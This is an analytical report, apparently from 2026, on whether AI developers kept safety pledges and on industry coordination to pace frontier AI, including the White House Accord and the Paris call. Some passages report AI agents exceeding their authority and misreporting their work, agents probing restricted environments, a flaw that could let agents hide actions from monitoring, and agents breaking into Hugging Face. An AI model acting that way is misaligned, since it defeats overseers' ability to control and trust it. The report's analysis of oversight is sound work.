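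OpenAI's decision to cancel the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of restraint. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's failures included tests of honesty. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within the limits of its authority and how it described its work to users. OpenAI based its decision on these tests, not on harm to anyone outside the company. But businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done, so cancelling the launch also served OpenAI's commercial interest. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers wanted.

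### From October to December

OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, without access to the internet. Before resuming, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published further weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations had still not verified the repairs three weeks after training resumed.

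This shows that OpenAI decided alone when its safeguards were good enough. The repairs may have been sound, so we can't conclude that it restarted too early. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in other dangerous industries, as something OpenAI was still working towards.

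OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. There is no report that OpenAI shortened its tests or lowered its requirements to meet that date, although the timing might suggest that competition hurried the release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published a day later, cites the training pause and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 as examples of pacing, and acknowledges that the company's safety requirements slow its releases.

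Customers received GPT-6.2 about two and a half to seven weeks after they would have received GPT-6.1, depending on the latter's planned release day in October. Anthropic's training pause also lasted only weeks. These delays show that competition doesn't prevent developers from stopping, but they were short enough for a company to make up with its next model. None of the pauses required a developer to give up a lead for good, and Anthropic has said it will no longer promise to wait if waiting would require that.

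## Did developers keep their joint pledges of 2023 to 2025?

OpenAI decided on its own when to resume training in October 2026. But AI developers have also made safety promises together, usually at a government's invitation, and several outside groups have checked whether the developers kept them. The results matter to any company deciding how far to trust its rivals.

| | What companies took on | How a breach could come to light | Penalty |
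|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Eight promises, including safety tests, protection of unreleased models and public reports | A missing report is visible, but most other breaches are not | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Joint work on good practice and, since March 2025, voluntary sharing of information on threats | Hardly at all, since members choose what to share | None announced |
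| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Set limits on risk, stop if safeguards can't keep a model within them, and publish a safety framework by February 2025 | A missing framework is obvious, but a crossed limit may not be | None |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | Give a regulator a safety framework that meets set criteria | The regulator can compare the framework with the criteria | Fines under the EU's AI Act |

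### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

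The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders try to make their models misbehave (red-teaming), and to share information about risks with one another and governments. They also promised to protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that a thief could copy to run a model. They would reward people who reported flaws, help users recognise AI-made sound and images, and publish reports on the abilities and limits of major new models. The last two commitments were to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

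The July text applied only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". It didn't make clear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each release. On the second reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could have released one model after another without the promises ever applying. The September version closed this gap by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best.

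Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They answered each one for all 16 companies using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every answer. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

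Companies earned 53% of the points on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The commitment to label AI-made sound and images had the highest average score, 92%, but many companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either. The commitment to protect model weights had the lowest, 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

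A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised to publish reports, but not to prove publicly that they kept their other commitments, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Scores can also be too generous. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

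The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places, averaging 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. Not all of this difference can be credited to the Forum. Its members are large AI developers, whereas some of the other signatories hardly develop models and so had little to report on several questions. Membership also earned points directly, because Wang and her co-authors counted it as evidence of sharing information about risks.

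The study also can't show how much the commitments changed anyone's behaviour, because companies already tested models and published reports before July 2023, and nobody scored the companies at the time. Wang and her co-authors recommend that, about six months after signing, companies report what they did on each commitment, partly to show what they would not have done otherwise.

### The deadline set at Seoul

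The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced a more demanding pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of an AI summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, including Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia and 01.AI joined later, bringing the total to twenty.

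Each company pledged to decide what level of severe risk was intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and publish both in a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Each also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), allows companies to change their approach as the science develops if they explain the change publicly.

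The promise to publish a framework is unusually easy to check, because anyone can see whether a company has done it.

| Date | What counters found |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Four companies had frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic |
| February 2025, just after the deadline | 10 of the 16 original signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise |
| December 2025 | 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework |
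| June 2026 | Z.ai still had none, and Mistral had no full one |

The first count comes from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The second comes from The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that gave no company more than a B− and failed six. The December count comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which lists six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

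The deadline probably had some effect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks in 2025. Some were late, such as xAI's. It first published a draft, and the version listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates from 20 August 2025, more than six months after the summit. The companies that published nothing were criticized in a few reports but faced no other visible consequence. They included all three Chinese signatories, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, and also companies from Europe, the United States and the Middle East.

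### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a document that promises very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

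Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. Companies could therefore score much higher by adopting what their rivals already do, even though low scores are to be expected when a young industry is measured against standards that others took decades to develop. The gap was widest in governance, which includes who can stop a release and who audits that decision. Copying the best practices there would give a score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis, where some methods don't exist yet, the figures were 39% and 17%.

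A lack of scientific knowledge can't explain all the gaps, because seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, which other industries have used for decades. Companies of this size can easily afford audits, but they may avoid them because an audit limits what the chief executive can do when a release is late.

Some of the weakest parts of the frameworks are ones that the Seoul text required. Its signatories agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable test. Most frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause. Even an outsider with full access to such a company might be unable to tell whether it had broken its promise.

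These scores cover only written promises, as Stelling and her co-authors acknowledge. A company may do careful work that isn't in its framework, or ignore a framework that scores well.

The promise to stop has been the hardest to maintain. By mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause unilaterally, in some cases through clauses that depend on their rivals' conduct. The Seoul text makes no exception for careless rivals, so these clauses fit poorly with its plain meaning. But the text lets each company set its own limits and revise its approach if it explains why, which gives the companies a defence. None of them is publicly known to have developed or deployed a model that it admitted exceeded its own limit.

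### Grades for nine companies

The most recent broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades and the grades for three of the six areas.

| Company | Signed at Seoul? | Overall | Information sharing | Safety framework | Existential safety |
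|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | B− | C | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | Yes | D− | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | D | D− | F |
| xAI | Yes | F | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F | D− | F | F |

Mistral and xAI both signed the Seoul commitments, yet Mistral scored lower than DeepSeek and xAI scored lower than Alibaba, neither of which signed. Nine companies are too few for a statistical test, but rivals evidently can't infer much about what a company will do from its signature alone.

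The three leading companies got their best grades for information sharing and their worst for existential safety, which covers preparing for AI that humans might be unable to control. This could mean they prefer publishing documents to solving hard problems. It could equally mean nobody knows how to solve those problems yet, in which case more effort might not have raised their grades much.

Of the eight companies also graded the previous winter, four had lower grades, one had a higher grade and three had the same grade. The index has changed over time (an edition in 2025 had 33 indicators), so small changes in grades may reflect changes in the index rather than in the companies.

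The index relies mostly on public documents, supplemented by a survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey. These are four of the bottom five companies, and we can't tell how much of their low ranking is due to missing answers rather than poor safety work. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers who publish their model weights and leave customers to add their own controls. Axios also notes that the institute campaigns against rapid AI development and that several reviewers share its concerns. Those reviewers may grade more harshly than others would, but that alone wouldn't explain the large gaps between companies.

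### Do companies keep only the cheap promises?

A natural explanation for these results is that companies keep promises that cost little and are easy to observe, and neglect those that cost a lot or are hard to observe. The study of the White House commitments allows a rough test of this. The costs in the table are estimates, since nobody has measured them.

| What the commitment asked for | Likely cost | Visible from outside? | Companies with credit |
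|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Low | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | Low | Yes | 16 of 16 |
| Help the public understand AI | Low | Yes | 0 of 16 |
| Red-team for every risk on the list | High | Partly | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public safety information with government | Moderate | Partly | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | High | No | 1 of 16 |

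Most of the table fits the explanation, but public education and rewards for reporting flaws don't. Such rewards cost a large company little and are easy to advertise, yet the average score for that commitment was only 34%, and half of the companies scored zero. A reward scheme invites outsiders to find embarrassing faults, so it may hurt a company's reputation more than its finances, whereas a report on what a model can do also serves as advertising.

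The eight companies that make AI models for sound or images averaged 84% on labelling AI-made content, even though labelling takes real engineering work. Six of the eight helped to run the industry body that sets a technical standard for recording where content came from. With a common standard, each company knew what to build and could see whether its rivals had built it. Labelling also does little to slow a company in the race for more capable models.

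The last row of the table can't support the explanation. If every company had an excellent programme against insider threats but kept it secret, the study would have given the same low score as if none of them had one. Only someone with access to the companies' internal practices could check whether they neglect promises that outsiders can't observe.

Promises that are burdensome to keep and at least partly visible to outsiders make a better test. In November 2023, at the Bletchley Park summit in England, four major developers agreed to let a British government institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of them had still not given the agreed access in late April 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic later signed agreements that let the institute's American counterpart test their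 models directly.

The promise to pause requires an even greater sacrifice, and four leading companies weakened it. This evidence suggests that a promise's commercial value predicts compliance better than its visibility does. Companies kept their promises most reliably when doing so helped them sell products or followed a standard they already shared, and least reliably when it might have made them fall behind their rivals.

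### What the Frontier Model Forum does

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023) lists the forum's aims, including research, independent evaluations and best practices for developing frontier models. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. In June 2026 the forum still had only these six members, so xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer remained outside.

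Its most concrete achievement is an agreement to share information, which all its members signed in March 2025, twenty months after the Forum began. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, it covers three kinds of information:

- flaws in models, such as prompts that get past a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or tamper with a model;
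- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* stated that members had shared information of all three kinds, including collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The update gave no figures for each company's contribution, and outsiders cannot check its account. The claim is still plausible, because companies have good reason to share this material. A trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, and a company that warns its rivals can expect warnings in return while giving up almost no commercial advantage.

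In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a committee of the US Congress that the Forum had also allocated more than $10 million to research and evaluations on AI security. He didn't call for particular laws because the Forum has a policy against lobbying, but he asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust law allows companies to share.

The Forum's published accounts describe no inspections of members, no duty to share information and no penalty for ignoring its guidance. This limits the Forum's use for race avoidance, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model an agreement to slow down holds only if each company finds out quickly when its rival speeds up. A company may tell its rivals about a dangerous capability before it releases the model, which could give them an early warning. But the company decides whether to tell them, and one that was secretly racing would have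 a strong reason not to.

### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union took a different approach with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the EU's AI Act imposes the underlying duties on them either way. As Stelling and colleagues explain, developers of the models that pose the greatest risks can show that they comply with the Act by signing. Those that sign must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria.

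Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

A company can't be fined just for refusing to sign, but it then has to show the regulator by other means that it complies, and it can expect more questions. If it fails to meet its duties under the Act, the European Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave the Commission this power from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how the Commission will use it.

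The code also has signatories give their frameworks to a regulator, whereas at Seoul they promised to publish them. Mistral's last place in the *AI Safety Index* doesn't show that it has broken the code, because the company may have given the AI Office documents that the index's reviewers never saw. A regulator can use such documents to enforce the law, but they reassure Mistral's rivals only if those rivals trust the regulator.

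California's law SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. That is a small sum for a leading developer. The rule may also encourage weak or vague promises, because they are harder to violate. The European criteria leave less room for such promises because they specify what a framework must contain.

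The laws seem to have had some influence. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and even Meta, which had refused to sign the code, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. But the institute's reviewers found that the new frameworks sometimes lacked measurable limits, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the final decision. Over the same period, all of these companies except xAI were weakening their promises to pause, so the laws do not yet seem to have made companies more willing to pause.

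## What did developers agree to in 2026?

European and Californian law binds each developer whatever its rivals do. In the second half of 2026, developers and their employees began to discuss publicly whether to slow down together. News reports often call the results agreements, but some are statements of opinion about what ought to happen, and others are pledges, in which a company promises to do something itself. A few are working arrangements, with people, access or rules already in place.

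To help avoid a race, a text should commit someone to a shared safety standard or slower development, and others should be able to tell if they break that commitment.

| | What it is | Common standard? | Slower pace? | Could others recognise a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Employees' statement | No | No, only a request for tools | It contains no promise to break |
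| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, September | Each company's own pledge; at Anthropic a working arrangement by November | No | No | Yes, evaluators would notice if they lost access |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Plan for a working arrangement | That is its purpose | Not in the reported plan | Not until it has rules |
| White House Accord, September | Joint pledge | Not yet | No | Partly, because some steps have dates |
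| Paris call, November | Joint pledge | Yes, but the standards are still to come | No | Hardly, until they exist |

### The employees' letter

At the end of July, employees of several frontier developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The full text is in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi. The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They warned that society "may need the option to buy time", but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and nobody has the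 tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools.

The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they named no speed, threshold or date. Fortune (2026) called the letter's language "notably careful and slightly vague". thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and wise, because it let people sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. The Asilomar organisers had also won wide support with a sentence that left the hard questions open. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He objected in particular to its suggestion that security measures could contain a superintelligent system that keeps improving itself.

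akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) includes a copy of the signature page that a GitHub user saved on 28 July. It shows 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous, and the total soon passed 1,200. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, though these shares are rough estimates based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Few if any signatures came from xAI.

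Anthropic and OpenAI then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. This wording leaves OpenAI free to decide that the time hasn't come.

Seventy signatories added public comments, and these show how little they had settled.

- **When to slow down.** Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown in the near future, or even an indefinite ban. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet.
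- **Who should act.** John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted binding regulation, because she thought the risks too serious for voluntary commitments alone.
- **Whom to include.** Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advance.
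- **What to cover.** Brandon Houghton, also of OpenAI, warned that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced capabilities into private systems that outsiders can't examine.

Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing could do more harm than good if governments or companies did it carelessly. He signed because he preferred having a plan to improvising in a crisis.

A few comments also address whether competition has already weakened safety work. Hadfield wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, a software engineer at Google, felt that competition forced all the labs to minimise their work on catastrophic risks. Both work inside the companies and had little to gain by writing this. But neither named a test that a company had dropped or a decision that a rival had caused, so their comments support the suspicion that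 competition weakens safety work but don't document a case of it.

### Can a company slow down alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training within weeks of the letter, without any agreement between them. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no laboratory "can afford to pull the brake alone", which is too strong if taken literally. The signatories made the narrower claim that competition puts pressure on companies not to slow down, which fits well with how short the pauses were.

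A pause by one developer can prevent an accident at that company, but it gives society little of the extra time that the signatories wanted, because the frontier keeps moving as long as another leading developer continues.

The letter doesn't establish that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because companies in an assurance game would support a joint slowdown too. The two games differ in whether a company would still race if it were sure that its rivals would not, and the letter doesn't address this.

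If the companies are in an assurance game, the letter may have helped by making each more confident that its rivals would cooperate. Jeff Klingner of Google hoped for this effect, writing that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, and in both China and the United States, see that the others also want to slow down. But about 96% of the employees at the three companies didn't sign, and most signers have no control over training budgets or release dates.

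### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter he had signed, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

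Amodei also explained why he had not supported a slowdown in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Current models do show the failures researchers need to understand. He believed an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety work.

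He wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time without developers losing their commercial advantage or the United States losing its lead. That depends on who takes part. Suppose American companies are one year away from a critical capability and slow to half speed, so they reach it in two years. If all their rivals also slow to half speed, nobody's position changes. But a foreign rival that is one year behind and stays at full speed will reach it at the same time, and the American lead will be gone. The three steps of his plan are partly meant to address this problem.

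The first step is for each frontier developer to give embedded evaluators employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei put this step first because rivals can't rely on a promise to slow down unless someone can verify it. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

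In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei thought some forms of this coordination would need government support because they raise legal difficulties. But he argued that laws take time while AI advances quickly, so companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). He expected this to work better once permanent evaluators could verify the results.

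The third step is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) sets out the levels of agreement that Amodei considered, from easiest to hardest:

1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons;
2. tests of models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, possibly through a global standards body;
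3. a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other. In his view, slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. The comparison is imperfect because inspectors can count missiles, while a limit on self-improvement would first need an agreed measure of how fast AI is improving.

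Anthropic made only one unconditional promise in the essay. After describing the embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote that Anthropic "is unilaterally committing to this step now". The remaining promises to delay in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, depend on what rivals do. The promise about evaluators is easy to verify, since they would know if Anthropic cut off their access, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to a slower pace. The essay's sentence about the need to slow down refers to the whole industry, and the steps that would limit anyone's speed require other companies or governments to act too.

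The evaluators would mainly judge the company against its own commitments, so a developer with weak commitments could get a good report by keeping them. A common standard would close this gap, which is a reason to want the second step as well as the first.

### The other chief executives' replies

Sam Altman was the only one of the four leading rivals reported to have answered with a promise. He agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development, said people at OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, and promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. According to ABC News, he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Like Anthropic's promise, his covered outside access to the company but not the speed of its development.

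Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that he outlined no specific policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them is a much weaker idea than Amodei's. It could reduce misuse by customers, but the companies would still be racing to improve their internal models. Rivals would also see less of one another's progress, so the lag in monitoring it would grow.

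The Straits Times reports that Demis Hassabis also supported the call, but it reports no new promise from him. Mark Zuckerberg didn't join the call for an industry-wide slowdown. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells chips to most of these companies, called the alarming predictions about AI "irresponsible".

The two governments whose support Amodei most needed both responded badly. President Donald Trump dismissed warnings about the risks of AI as "hoaxes". According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, China's state-run Global Times described the essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Such critics could point to Amodei's support for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China. Those restrictions protect the American lead during a slowdown, but make it harder to persuade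 China to slow down too.

### A standards body without a government

In July, Hassabis had proposed that the United States set up an organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States. He thought it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for the computing power for large tests.

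On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on this idea. About ten days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies tentatively planned to call the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and had considered several well-known people for chief executive. According to the reports summarised in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The reports describe no enforcement powers.

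According to Stan, the companies had originally wanted a body under federal supervision, but the idea stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Without that supervision, the body lacks much of what makes FINRA effective, because three AI companies can't require Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer to join. Even the founding companies may be free to leave if they dislike a test result.

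Smaller companies may also distrust standards that the market leaders write. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but, The Straits Times reports, objected to who writes them and whose interests they protect. The leaders could partly address this objection by giving smaller developers and independent experts a real vote on the standards.

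This body comes closer to the Asilomar principle than any other arrangement developers discussed in 2026, because its main task would be to set a safety standard for competitors. It was still a plan in September. Some websites have since described it as launched, but neither the companies nor a major news organisation has confirmed this. The companies' own target also extended into 2027, so it is safer to treat the body as still planned as of December 2026.

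### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of five companies and the president of a sixth signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names them as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Huang of Nvidia. The commitments fit on one page and consist of four layers of control:

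1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same thing.
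4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding", but The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it imposes no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and sets no technical standards for what an auditor must test. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law as the technology develops, and that they were committed to the measures regardless.

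The accord addresses a weakness, because most developers' safety frameworks earned no credit for internal audit in 2025. But none of the four layers explicitly gives the auditor or the committee the power to stop a release.

The accord also doesn't slow anyone down. It suited Amodei, who had called for a slowdown two weeks earlier, Huang, who had attacked the warnings behind that call, and Zuckerberg, who saw no need for the whole industry to slow. Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step" in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. People with such different views can probably agree only on a text that doesn't address speed.

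The accord could still lead to a common standard, because the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. The original text set no date for agreeing on a standard and didn't require companies to adopt one. It therefore left each company to decide what its controls should achieve, and the auditor to judge whether they achieved it. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is a reason for caution, because outside audits of procedures achieved little there.

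On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's AI task force and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House's account, which lists SpaceX in place of xAI.

| Date | What the companies are to do | Could outsiders tell? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Only if the company or the auditor discloses it |
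| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Yes |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Only if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Only if the company discloses it |

The dates make the accord much easier to check than it was in September. A company without an auditor on 1 January will have missed a deadline, where before it could have said it was still looking for one. The wording varies in strength, though. According to the White House, the companies "committed" to having minimum standards but "will aim" to hold the board meetings.

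The standards due in January are "internal", so six companies could meet the deadline with six different standards. Each company must also hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and possibly before the planned standards body exists to certify auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to help set the standards they audit against. If each company negotiates those standards separately with an auditor it pays, companies may be least likely to hire the strictest auditors.

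Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board. That may improve the company's decisions, but it gives competitors little reason to trust the company more. Competitors would learn most if the companies published their auditors' names, the scope of each audit and the main findings.

### The Paris call

In November a different group of companies made broader promises. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". According to the Canadian news site BetaKit, the companies promised to:

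- permit some independent testing of their models;
- disclose what their frontier models can do, along with their limits and risks;
- give early warning of problems, and shut systems down when they go wrong;
- develop common technical standards and adhere to them.

The last promise goes further than the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to establish standards but did not explicitly agree to follow the same ones. The declaration also brought in Cohere, whose head, Gomez, had accused the largest laboratories of forming a cartel two months earlier. He had objected that a few American companies might write the rules, and a declaration with several governments and smaller developers may have seemed fairer to him.

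However, nobody has written the standard, so a company can't breach it. The promise to shut systems down is hard to apply without agreement on how serious a failure must be to require a shutdown. It also covers only what a company does after something goes wrong, so it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

When BetaKit reported the declaration, Google, Meta, and the American and Chinese governments had not signed it. The call remains open to new signatories. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to follow common standards that Google, one of their closest competitors, has not accepted, although Google is working with them on the separate standards body. If that body and the Paris signatories each write their own standards, a company could choose whichever set is easier to meet.

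### From pledges to proposals for a law

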